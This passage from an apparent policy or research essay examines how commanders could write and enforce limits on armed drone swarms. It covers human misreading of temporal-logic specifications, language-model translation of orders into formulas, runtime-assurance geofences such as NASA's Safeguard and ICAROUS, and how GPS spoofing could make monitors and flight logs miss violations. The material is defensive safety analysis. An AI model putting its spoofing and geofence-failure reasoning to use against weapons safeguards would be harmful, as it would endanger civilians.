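A commander who has chosen a clearance still has to make sure that the formula enforces it. The argument that lawyers and commanders can review written limits before launch also depends on their ability to check this. Several experiments have tested that ability, and people did badly in most of them.

### Judging what a rule permits

Engineers often describe temporal logic as "human-interpretable". In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory examined 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on people. They then ran their own experiment with Pentagon funding.

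Sixty-two adults took part in the study, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case paired a map of a capture-the-flag game on a grid with an STL specification for the blue team's robots. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the stationary red robots. Participants chose among three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plans satisfy it and still lose.

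An invented case of the same kind shows why this is hard. Blue starts at home, with a red robot between it and the flag, and has 20 moves to win. The specification is:

◇[0,10] (at flag) ∧ ◇[0,20] (at home) ∧ □[0,20] ¬(at red)

The specification says that blue must reach the flag within 10 moves, be at home at some point within 20, and never enter the red robot's square. It allows blue to take the flag, stay there until time runs out, and lose, because blue is already at home at move 0, which satisfies the second condition. This is easy to miss when picturing a winning plan, in which blue goes around the red robot, takes the flag and returns. To require a return, the specification should include ◇[0,10] (at flag ∧ ◇[0,10] at home).

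On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants approved valid specifications more often than they rejected them, but they did the same with specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. When reviewing engagement limits, wrongly approving a rule is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, which usually causes a delay, because a bad rule can allow an unlawful strike.

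Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so symbols were not the main problem. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those familiar with formal methods were slightly more accurate, but they were highly confident either way. A commander therefore cannot treat an expert's confidence as evidence that the limits are correct.

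### Practice with examples

The same laboratory then tried a teaching method in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). This time a blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red one. Fifty-five people each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50 percent. The specifications used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols.

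A control group only judged the specifications. Two other groups had to draw three winning paths for the robot before calling a specification valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Condition | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
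| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. But Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, which left only 13 to 15 in each group. The experiment could therefore reliably detect only improvements of about 16 points or more, so drawing paths may still have a modest benefit. Scores were higher than in 2023, but this is not evidence of progress, because the test offered two answers instead of three, which makes a guess more likely to be correct.

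In the group without feedback, 34 percent of the paths broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. Surprisingly, when a specification was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it but did not find a path that obeyed it but still lost.

One participant avoided this trap by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A lawyer could review the order to the twelve drones similarly, by looking for the worst strike that obeys every limit.

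The follow-up did not confirm the bias toward approval, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. But Siu and colleagues found signs of a similar bias when they reanalyzed data from an earlier study of students. The bias may depend on how researchers ask the question, in which case planners might be able to reduce it by asking differently. Overconfidence was more persistent. Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any of the three groups.

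### Writing is harder than reading

The earlier study, *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic in a research talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Two people who were there decided to find out how common such mistakes are, and they and their coauthors ran four rounds of surveys. The first round identified questions that students often got wrong. The later rounds tested writing (turning an English sentence into a formula) separately from reading (explaining a formula in English).

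| Participants | Errors in writing | Errors in reading |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied the logic, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

The most common writing mistake was leaving out □ ("always"). Without it, the formula release → distance(g, h) ≥ 500 in the order to the drones bans strikes near the hospital only at the first instant, 14:00. A drone could bomb the hospital at 14:01 without violating the formula.

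Readers often misunderstood "until". About half of the students in 2021 did not realize that the condition after "until" must eventually come true. Readers also tended to describe a condition correctly but attach it to the wrong moment.

If the researchers' error rate in writing applied independently to each of the seven formulas in the drone order, only about 10 percent of such orders would contain no mistakes. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Greenman and colleagues deliberately chose questions that had caused trouble, and participants were not supposed to test what their formulas meant. Still, the error rate is a good reason not to have commanders write formulas by hand.

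The lower error rates for reading are only partly reassuring, because they come from explaining one short formula. A reviewer of engagement limits has to work out everything that a set of formulas permits on a particular map, which is much harder.

### Maps and templates

A commander who draws a no-strike zone on a map does not have to write coordinates or inequalities. Some mistakes are also easier to see on a map, such as measuring the 500 meters from the hospital's center instead of its walls. But a circle does not show that a limit expires at 14:40, or whether it restricts where the drones fly, where their weapons land, or both. Participants in both Lincoln Laboratory experiments had a map and still misjudged many specifications.

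Templates address the missing "always". The commander fills in the blanks of a tested sentence, such as "Strike nothing within __ meters of __ at any time before the last drone lands", and software supplies the formula. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) found that eight patterns covered 674 of the 678 formulas in a collection of robot tasks. However, they chose the patterns after looking at the formulas, and the tasks involved visiting places, moving objects and taking photos. Engagement rules with exceptions may need many more patterns. Commanders could also still overlook the crowded bus unless the template's designer thought to include civilians near the target.

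### Examples and counterexamples

Software can also show people what their rules allow. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), on safety rules for automated driving, describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates examples of behavior that fit a formula. The user compares the examples with the intended meaning, then revises the formula. Even people with a background in logic reported that the tool helped them, but this was not the result of a controlled test.

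Hurley and colleagues propose showing reviewers the flights with the lowest robustness, which only just satisfy the rules. For the drone order, reviewers would see a strike 501 meters from the hospital's center, and the commander might notice how close it is to the end wall. But this method would miss a strike on the tank beside the bus, because that strike could satisfy every limit by a wide margin. To find it, the simulation would have to include civilian traffic and look for strikes that harm people as well as strikes near a boundary.

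Other software checks whether rules contradict each other. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) gives an example of two railroad rules that no signal can satisfy together, though an engineer would struggle to see this at a glance. The first requires an angle to reach at least 80 once in every stretch of 16 time steps. The second requires the angle to stay below 60 for 21 steps, starting 20 steps after it reaches 80.

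A check for contradictions would find the cases in the 2023 experiment where no plan was possible, but not those where blue could lose. A weapon's limits are more dangerous when they permit too much than when they are impossible to obey.

People can also teach a rule interactively instead of writing it. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), 27 people taught robots to set a table, and the robots made no mistakes in the test runs. But the median similarity between the learned and true rules was only 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. A robot can therefore pass its tests with a slightly wrong rule, and a swarm trained this way could meet a situation in combat where the error matters.

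### Orders translated by language models

The remedy attracting the most attention is to let commanders write in plain language and have a language model translate it into formulas. The accuracy of the translation depends heavily on the sentences. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specialized translator tested on sentences whose meaning depends on context. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models released in 2025 on a varied set of 15 software requirements, with five attempts at each. Schön and colleagues published results in November 2026 for newer models on three sets of robot instructions.

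| Test | Translator | Correct in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that depend on context (*NeuroNL2LTL*) | Specialized translator | 27.8% |
| 15 software requirements (Newcomb and Ochoa) | GPT 5.2, the best of six, first attempt | 83% |
| Everyday robot tasks (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% |
| Sentences with unfamiliar, nested structures (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |
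| | GPT-6 Astra | 73.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.2% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 96.2% |

The mine rover's commands are the closest to a military order. One command is to fetch a charge, blast a vein of ore, leave the blast zone within 60 seconds and return to the exit. Schön and colleagues also built a small translator for these commands that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. It was right 95.4 percent of the time and took about 1.3 seconds per command on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Drones in a swarm could carry a similar translator and use it while jammed.

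A model that translated each of the seven limits in the drone order with 97.2 percent accuracy would still get at least one formula wrong in about 18 percent of such orders, assuming its errors were independent.

Exceptions cause particular trouble. One requirement given to the six models permitted a manual override except under EMCON and HERO, two military conditions that restrict radio emissions. Only 17 percent of the attempts were right. GPT 5-mini, for example, wrote a formula that permits the override when neither condition applies but does not forbid it when one does. Rules of engagement often have this form. Suppose a commander says that the drones may strike armored vehicles except near the hospital. The wrong and right translations could look like this:

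Wrong: □[0,60] (distance(g, h) ≥ 500 → permitted)

Right: □[0,60] (release → distance(g, h) ≥ 500)

The wrong formula grants permission far from the hospital without forbidding anything near it. A hurried reader could easily approve it because it contains the right place and number.

The models also did badly, with 27 percent correct, on a rule that the person who starts a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many of the formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. Models could make the same mistake with an order that gives scouts and armed drones different permissions.

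### Who checks the translation?

Automatic checks are not enough to show that a formula has the intended meaning. Of the formulas from *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2 percent passed tests that they were syntactically correct, satisfiable and not trivially true, but only 27.8 percent had the intended meaning.

Melani and colleagues write that these translations need accurate human supervision, but the Lincoln Laboratory experiments give little reason to expect that people reading formulas can supervise accurately. Supervision is still needed when a model makes several attempts. With five attempts, GPT 5.2 produced at least one correct formula for 93 percent of the requirements, but Newcomb and Ochoa point out that somebody has to pick out the correct one, and that person would probably need to know some temporal logic. They had the models explain each formula in plain words for readers who don't know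 temporal logic, but did not test whether those readers would catch mistakes. An obvious risk is that a model will explain what the order meant instead of what its formula does.

Comparing independent translations would help in some cases. Software can determine whether two formulas are equivalent, which is how Schön and colleagues scored their translators. If two models translate the hospital rule differently, the software could show the commander a strike that one version forbids and the other allows, so the commander would judge a concrete event instead of a formula. But the comparison misses an error when the models make the same mistake, and a majority vote on the EMCON rule would probably have produced a wrong formula.

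Some orders can't be translated correctly until someone clarifies them. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a requirement in a standard test set that includes the words "if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", which no translator could be expected to get right. "Armored vehicles" is good English but leaves open whether the commander meant to include armored ambulances. A translator for weapons should ask for clarification in such cases. Schön and colleagues designed theirs to work without it, which suits a rover in a mine better than an armed drone.

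### The Pentagon's voice-command contest

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is already paying for software of this kind through its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, a contest that began on January 13, 2026. DIU wants people to be able to give orders in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". According to ExecutiveGov, the winning software would turn voice, text or touch input into coordinated actions by many vehicles while preserving human oversight. AI Spectrum India's *The US Defence Announces 100M Prize for AI Orchastrator* lists requirements to convert speech into a universal command format and to keep logs that people can review later.

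On November 19, the Pentagon announced that the program had advanced and said it would publish the results when the contest ends (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). Until then, there is no public figure for how often the software misinterprets a constraint.

Companies have shown parts of the idea. NextGen Defense describes footage from Scout AI in which the company's Fury software confirms human orders, sends ground vehicles into hiding and launches drones from them, and one drone attacks the target. As with the Swedish test, one success is weak evidence of reliability.

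Spoken orders can also be misheard, for example "fifty" as "fifteen". Radio operators guard against this by reading an order back. But software that repeats the commander's words correctly may still have built the wrong formula from them. It would be more useful for the software to describe a consequence of the formula, for instance that the drones may strike a tank beside an occupied bus, and ask whether the commander accepts that.

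### An experiment with commanders

These studies do not show how well military staffs would do. Most participants were students or members of the public, who worked alone on small grids for a few dollars. A real staff has training, knows its equipment and can discuss a limit at length. The 2024 specifications were also unusually awkward, because Hurley and colleagues described places only by coordinates. They deliberately avoided rules about distance from an enemy, which would have been easier to understand. The hospital rule is also about distance, so it may be easier to understand than the specifications they tested.

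Other differences suggest that the task is harder in practice, where orders are longer, the terrain is more complicated, and planners may have minutes instead of hours. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their 45 percent figure to real operations.

A better experiment would recruit commanders with their lawyers and planners and give them realistic missions. Each commander would first judge whether a set of simulated strikes was acceptable. This would record their intent independently of any formula. The researchers would then write specifications for the same missions and plant an error in half of them, such as a missing "always", a reversed exception or an expiry time that is too early.

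The researchers would randomly assign each team to review the specifications by reading formulas with a specialist's help, using maps and templates, reading a language model's explanation, or viewing simulated strikes chosen to expose gaps. They would mainly measure the share of flawed specifications that teams approve with each method. They would also record how many sound specifications the teams reject, how long they take and how confident they are.

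A study would need about 200 flawed specifications per method to distinguish reliably between a method that misses 10 percent of the flaws and one that misses 20 percent, and more if each team reviews several specifications. Half of the teams should work against a deadline, because a team that catches nearly every flaw in an afternoon may catch far fewer in ten minutes.

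## How a geofence is enforced in flight

Even a correctly written geofence works only if the drone enforces it. Checking the fence is easy, but the drone must also react early enough to stop before the boundary, and it must stop even if its flight software has failed.

### A boundary inside the autopilot

Many commercial drones have a built-in geofence, usually as part of the autopilot, the software that flies the aircraft. The geofence then runs on the same computer and uses the same sensors, so if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, describes the reliability of existing geofences as unknown and notes that most commercial autopilots do not meet aviation safety standards. It also cites an August 2010 test in which a Fire Scout, a US Navy uncrewed helicopter,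 stopped responding to commands and entered protected airspace around Washington.

A long record of flights without a breach is weak evidence that a geofence is reliable, because the autopilot failed near a boundary in hardly any of those flights. Most geofences also rely on satellite navigation alone, which an enemy can jam or spoof.

The manufacturer can also change what a geofence does. In January 2025, DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, announced that it would replace the blocks on its US no-fly zones with warnings. Pilots can now dismiss the warning and fly on. DJI reasoned that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight, and US regulators do not require manufacturers to build in geofences. For a commander, such a change would turn a hard constraint into an advisory one. A force that buys commercial drones needs to know whether the boundary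 software works today and who can change it.

### A simple monitor over complex software

Runtime assurance leaves the autopilot's complex software unchanged and adds a simpler system that takes over before that software breaks a limit. This is cheaper than making the whole autopilot trustworthy. Runtime assurance has four parts: an untrusted controller that normally flies the aircraft, a monitor that checks for an approaching violation, a backup action, and a switch between the controller and the backup.

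ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) gives the example of the F-16 fighter's ground-avoidance system. The untrusted controller in this system is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When the monitor predicts an imminent crash, the switch gives control to an autopilot that pulls the aircraft up, then returns control to the pilot.

*Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, by Neogi, Young and Dill, sets out conditions for a monitor and backup to work. Engineers must be able to state exactly what the monitor should check. The monitor must be independent of the system it checks, and engineers need stronger evidence that the monitor works correctly than they need for that system. The backup must always keep the aircraft safe or return it to safety.

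Geofences suit these conditions well, but the rule "attack only armored vehicles" does not, because its monitor would have to recognize armor more reliably than the drone's own software does. Developers who had a more reliable method would presumably already use it to choose targets.

### The room a drone needs to stop

A monitor that reacts at the boundary reacts too late. For a drone flying straight at it:

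stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

A drone flying at 25 meters per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², covers 12.5 meters before it starts to brake and 62.5 meters while braking, or 75 meters in total. If its position could be wrong by 10 meters, the monitor has to act 85 meters from the boundary. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the monitor could act about 32 meters from the boundary.

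A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn away from the boundary. At 25 meters per second in a 45-degree bank, its turning radius is about 64 meters, so it needs roughly that much room to turn before the boundary.

A fixed 85-meter buffer inside the edges of the box and around the hospital circle would remove about 13 percent of the area where the twelve drones may fly. A monitor that recalculates the buffer as each drone changes speed would remove less.

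### Safeguard warns, then ends the flight

NASA's Safeguard is a monitor of this kind, in a separate unit that engineers can attach to almost any small drone. Young, Dill and colleagues, in *SAFEGUARD*, and Dill and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Before takeoff, the operator loads one stay-in area and any number of stay-out areas. Each is a polygon with a minimum and maximum altitude.
2. In flight, the unit finds its position with its own satellite receiver, motion sensors and altimeter. It needs no data from the autopilot and no radio link.
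3. It repeatedly calculates how far the drone could travel if its motors lost power at that moment. It places a "terminate" line at that distance from the real boundary, and a warning line farther away.
4. If the drone crosses the warning line, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still stop or turn back.
5. If the drone crosses the terminate line, Safeguard signals a separate mechanism, which may cut power to the motors, open a parachute or force a landing.

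The planner should draw the polygon around the outside of the hospital circle. If a 16-sided polygon had its corners on the circle, the middle of each side would lie almost 10 meters inside it.

Safeguard uses two methods to check whether the drone is inside a polygon. One draws a line outward from the drone and counts the edges it crosses; an odd number means the drone is inside. The other counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone. Dill and colleagues proved many of the core calculations correct for numbers of unlimited precision, but real computers round numbers. They therefore also compared the code with the formal specification, using 200 points for each of 500 polygons, and checked that any disagreements lay very close to an edge.

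Neither method can detect an error in the map, and wrong coordinates for the hospital would give all twelve monitors the wrong boundary. Dill and colleagues therefore process boundary data under commercial aviation's standards for navigation databases, which cover accuracy, data corruption and a record of every change.

In one set of flight tests, Young and colleagues flew across a boundary many times with Safeguard not connected to the drone's controls, and found no false alarms or missed detections. They then connected it and flew an eight-rotor drone along a street at 8 meters per second, 30 meters up, toward a stay-out zone at an intersection. The drone "bounced" away from the zone three times. In another flight, they simulated a failed autopilot that did not respond to the warning, and the terminate signal made the drone land before it reached the zone.

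Unlike a forced landing, cutting the power does not require anything that can fly the aircraft. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of this method with an explosive wire cutter. Safeguard actually cut the power in two of the campaign's 48 flights, which totaled four hours in the air.

The first of these power cuts followed an unplanned loss of control. When the operator switched to automatic flight, the drone surged upward, began an emergency descent and drifted with the wind toward the boundary. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard cut the power first. The drone fell from about 39 meters and traveled an estimated 18 meters horizontally. In the other test, the drone flew toward the boundary as planned, at 4.9 meters per second, then fell from about 29 meters and traveled 15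 meters horizontally. Both falls ended inside the boundary.

Both drones also traveled farther than simple physics predicted, by about 6 and 3 meters, because of wind, drag and propellers that were still spinning. Geuther and colleagues recommended an extra 10-meter buffer for a competition where drones flew at up to 5 meters per second and 30 meters altitude. A drone that lost power at 25 meters per second and 100 meters altitude would fall for about 4.5 seconds and land 113 meters ahead, ignoring wind and drag. With the same delay and position error as before, Safeguard would have to cut the power about 135 meters from the boundary, compared with 85 meters for braking.

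### ICAROUS finds a way around

Safeguard can stop a mission but not continue it, whereas NASA's ICAROUS software can reroute a drone around a closed zone or another aircraft and then return it to its route. In *ICAROUS*, Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues divide this process into four stages. A detector predicts a conflict, a resolver works out ranges of maneuvers that would avoid it, an optimizer picks the maneuver that best suits the mission, and a final check confirms that the choice obeys the limits.

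| Part of ICAROUS | Formally verified? |
|---|---|
| Detecting conflicts with other aircraft | Yes, assuming that neither aircraft maneuvers |
| Detecting geofence crossings | Yes, for straight-line motion and with limits on rounding errors |
| Resolver | Yes |
| Optimizer | No |
| Final check | Yes |
| The program code itself | No; engineers compare it with the verified algorithms on difficult test cases |

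The optimizer can remain unverified because the other parts protect against its failures. If it produces no answer, the resolver still has a safe maneuver, though perhaps not an efficient one. Developers of swarm software could use a complicated planner in the same role. However, the proofs assume that information about the surroundings is correct, and the version that Consiglio and colleagues describe also assumes that no unexpected trees, birds or people are in the way.

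In *Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, Moore, Balachandran and colleagues report 123 NASA flights between June 2017 and March 2018, 74 of which used both ICAROUS and Safeguard. On one flight at 8 meters per second, ICAROUS steered the drone around two stay-out zones in both directions. On another, the researchers deliberately placed a waypoint outside the permitted area. The drone turned back at the boundary several times, then skipped that waypoint and continued to the next.

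Moore and colleagues observed no false alarms or missed detections by Safeguard, but they had not finished their detailed analysis. Even if all 74 flights had tested a boundary without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4 percent of flights, at 95 percent confidence.

They also sent a second aircraft across the drone's path. ICAROUS turned the drone away, but a replay of the flight data shows that the drone came closer to the other aircraft than the required 12 meters during the maneuver. ICAROUS considered only horizontal distance, and the researchers kept the two aircraft 20 meters apart in altitude, so this was not dangerous.

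### Choosing between several dangers

A drone near a boundary may also have a weak battery or people below it. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues tested a system that combines Safeguard with monitors for the battery, motors, navigation, radio link and nearby buildings. The system also predicts where the drone would crash if it lost control, and uses the number of people there and whether they are indoors to estimate the chance of hitting someone.

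When several monitors are triggered at once, the system picks the most urgent response. Landing immediately ranks first, then flying to an assigned landing place, then hovering. On one flight, the drone was too close to a virtual building, which required it to hover, and was approaching a virtual crowd, which required it to fly to its landing place. The system sent it to the landing place.

On 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the researchers only logged what the system would have done. On 54 more flights, until October 2023, the system controlled the autopilot, and a pilot took over after each maneuver. The software had more than 90,000 possible test cases. Neogi and colleagues reduced these to 472 relevant failures, then to 92 by removing duplicates. They ran all 92 in simulation, fixed the errors they found and ran the cases again.

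Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that tests with virtual buildings and crowds did not fully validate the system. It also relied on the ordinary autopilot to carry out its commands, so a complete version would need an independent controller in case the autopilot failed. Estimating harm is a promising idea for armed drones because the estimate depends on who is below, not only on a boundary drawn before launch. But the researchers supplied the crowds' positions, whereas a drone over a battlefield would have to detect real people.

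### What civil standards demand

The 2021 edition of the runtime assurance standard is still active, according to ASTM. It requires designers to measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and to set the trigger far enough inside the limit. Designers must also work out the system's coverage:

coverage = situations a monitor can detect AND a backup can handle

Operators may use the system only within its coverage. For example, if the wind is too strong for a drone to turn back from a hospital, the situation is outside the coverage even if the monitor works perfectly. The standard does not set a single failure rate. Designers use a separate safety assessment to decide how reliable the parts must be.

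European rules come closer to giving numbers. In September 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for deciding what an operator must show before a riskier drone flight. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) also keeps the version 2.0 material in force. *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), the EASA guidance that contains version 2.5, bases the safeguards an operator needs on how often the drone may lose control, and it counts flights over a large city near an airport as high-risk.

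In these rules, containment means keeping a drone that has lost control out of neighboring areas. The website EU Drone Port reports that version 2.5 divides containment into low, medium and high levels. Some requirements are looser than before, according to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace.

EASA's replies to comments on a method for demonstrating containment contain the clearest failure rates. The method assumes that a flight termination system has a 1 in 100 chance of failing per flight hour. An industry group objected that the draft also set a limit of one exit from the permitted area per 10,000 flight hours, which it considered inconsistent with the published rules. EASA partly accepted the comment.

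If a drone flew out of control toward the boundary once in 100 flight hours, and the termination system failed in one of every 100 such cases, the drone would leave its area about once in 10,000 hours. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, which is why the monitor is in a separate unit.

The twelve drones would fly for a total of eight hours during their 40-minute mission. At one exit per 10,000 hours, the chance of any of them leaving the box would be about 1 in 1,250. Demonstrating that rate through flight tests alone would take about 30,000 hours without an exit, compared with four hours in the campaign that tested the wire cutter. The rate would also hold only in conditions like those of the tests, and certification tests for civil drones don't include being shot at.

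### What changes when the drone is armed

Engineers working on civilian drones can accept a crash inside the permitted area. Dill and colleagues suggest cutting the power over an uninhabited field and using more careful methods, such as a parachute, near people. Every way of ending an armed drone's flight also brings down a warhead. A drone that loses power before it reaches the hospital circle may fall on a house or a road elsewhere in the box. A forced landing is gentler but leaves explosives on the ground for a civilian or an enemy to find.

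The backup action therefore has to make the warhead safe as well as stop the drone. It should also bring the drone down at a chosen place, like the fail-safe location Golden Horde's planners picked. The triggers for the backup action need rethinking too. Geuther and colleagues set Safeguard to end the flight if either of its two satellite receivers failed. That rule is sensible on a test range, but it could let an enemy with a jammer bring down the whole swarm.

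A flight boundary also does not limit where a weapon lands, so the order has a separate rule against strikes near the hospital. Suppose a drone flies toward the hospital at 25 meters per second, 100 meters up, and releases an unguided bomb 600 meters from the center. The drone is outside both the 500-meter circle and the 85-meter buffer, and it can then brake and obey its geofence. But the bomb keeps moving forward as it falls and lands about 113 meters ahead, inside the circle and 487 meters from the center.

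Engineers could enforce the strike rule with another monitor on the weapon release. It would predict the point of impact, allow for aiming error, and block the release if the weapon might land inside the circle. If the planners chose 500 meters without allowing for blast and fragments, they would have to add the weapon's hazard radius. Safeguard already does a similar calculation when it predicts where a falling drone will land.

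The backup action is also much simpler for weapon release than for flight, because the drone just keeps its weapon and needs no braking distance. Runtime assurance is therefore probably more useful at weapon release than at the edge of the box, at least for bombs that fall where the monitor predicts. A guided weapon could follow a moving tank into the hospital circle after release. If the drone itself is the weapon, there is no release to block, so the monitor would have to interrupt the dive, and below a certain height the drone could no longer pull up.

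### Monitors for a whole group

Most of NASA's tests involved one aircraft, and in the encounter between two, only one took evasive action. In 2024, Ancel and colleagues were still studying how to coordinate their risk system with a traffic-avoidance system, even on a single aircraft.

ASTM wrote its standard for a single runtime assurance system, but the standard allows several if they do not compete to control the same output. Twelve drones with one monitor each meet that condition, but they can still collide. A drone that turns back from the circle around the hospital could hit the one behind it. Two drones flying straight at each other, each at 25 meters per second, need 125 meters between them to brake, plus 25 meters for a half-second delay.

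In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) developed a method to keep robots from colliding with each other. A rule limits how fast each pair of robots may approach each other, given the distance left for braking. Software then changes the robots' commands as little as possible to satisfy all the rules. A central computer can do this for the whole group, or each robot can adjust its own commands to avoid its neighbors. They tested the method on wheeled robots whose ordinary controllers were designed to make them collide.

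Robots that avoid each other can also block each other, so the method includes small disturbances to break deadlocks. Wheeled robots can also stop, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving. With the hospital circle ahead and other drones on both sides, it might have no safe command left, even if every monitor works as designed. Planners could reduce this risk by spacing the drones farther apart near boundaries, but this would slow the search.

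A convincing test would fly all twelve drones with inert weapons and controllers deliberately made to cross boundaries, steer the drones toward each other and release weapons too close to the hospital circle. The testers would count exits, collisions and impacts inside the circle. They would also count how often the monitors interrupted a safe flight, because commanders may switch off a monitor that interferes too much. Because the errors are forced, the testers would not need 30,000 hours. They could require 299 successes in a row for each kind of error, the same standard as for the Swedish drone.

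## Geofences under GPS jamming and spoofing

All twelve drones could carry working monitors and still fly over the hospital, because a monitor compares the boundary with the position the drone reports, which may be wrong. Most drones get their position from satellite navigation, such as the US Global Positioning System (GPS), which an enemy can jam or spoof.

### A missing position and a false one

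A receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites about 20,000 kilometers away, according to Naharnet's *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports*. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, according to *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* by Traficom, the Finnish communications regulator. Jamming drowns them out with a stronger transmission, so the receiver can't determine its location or the time. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver calculates a wrong position.

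In a military setting, spoofing is more troublesome than jamming. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified* cites Ivo Müürsepp of Tallinn University of Technology, who compares jamming to "shouting over the real signal". A drone can usually detect jamming because its receiver stops producing positions, and its software can then switch to other sensors or end the mission. Spoofing may not trigger either response.

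Suppose spoofing shifts every reported position 600 meters east. A drone directly above the hospital would report a position 600 meters from the center, so a monitor using the same signal would detect no violation of the 500-meter rule. The rule against strikes near the hospital would fail too, because the drone calculates a target's position from its own, and a tank at the hospital gate would appear to be outside the circle.

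The flight log would contain the same false positions. An investigator who compared the log with the mission limits would conclude that the drone had obeyed them, which weakens the argument that written limits are easy to audit. The investigator would need a record that doesn't depend on the GPS receiver, such as stored camera images.

The time limit is easier to protect. A cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts only about 0.05 seconds in 40 minutes, so the drones can set their clocks before launch and ignore satellite time until they land.

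In 2012, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys used GPS spoofing to make a small helicopter drone drop toward the ground at a US test range. GPS interference is now routine in parts of Europe. Estonia's regulator said 85 percent of flights in the country experienced disruption, Bloomberg reported in August 2025 (Seputyte, Tammik and Eglitis, 2025).

A satellite navigation receiver that works on the ground may still fail in the air. Terrain, plants and buildings weaken interference near the ground, according to Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland*. Drones could therefore pass a pre-launch check and lose their position fixes soon after takeoff.

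### How position error uses up the margin

The 85-meter margin in the earlier example consists of 75 meters for stopping at 25 meters per second and 10 meters for position error. If jamming forces a drone to estimate its position from its own sensors, the error may grow by 1 percent of the distance it flies. At that rate, the error reaches 10 meters after one kilometer, which the drone covers in 40 seconds.

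After 8 kilometers, or a little over five minutes, the error could be 80 meters, almost the whole margin. A drone that starts to brake at a reported 85 meters from the hospital circle might be only 5 meters from it. Since it needs 75 meters to stop, it would end up 70 meters inside the circle.

The monitor can prevent this by enlarging the circle as the drone flies:

keep-out radius = 500 + 75 + 10 + 0.01 × distance flown since the last trusted fix

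All the distances are in meters, and a trusted fix is a position that the drone has good reason to believe. At 25 meters per second, the radius grows by 15 meters a minute, and the edges of the box have to move inward at the same rate. If the hospital is in the middle of the box, the drones lose most of their airspace before the mission ends:

| Minutes since the last trusted fix | Keep-out radius | Share of the permitted area still usable |
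|---|---|---|
| 0 | 585 m | 87% |
| 10 | 735 m | 65% |
| 20 | 885 m | 42% |
| 30 | 1,035 m | 21% |
| 40 | 1,185 m | 7% |

After about 28 minutes, the circle meets the shrinking edges of the box, and a drone on one side of the hospital can no longer cross to the other. After about 50 minutes, no usable area remains. If the error grew by 2 percent of the distance flown, the usable area would be gone after 25 minutes, well before the end of the mission.

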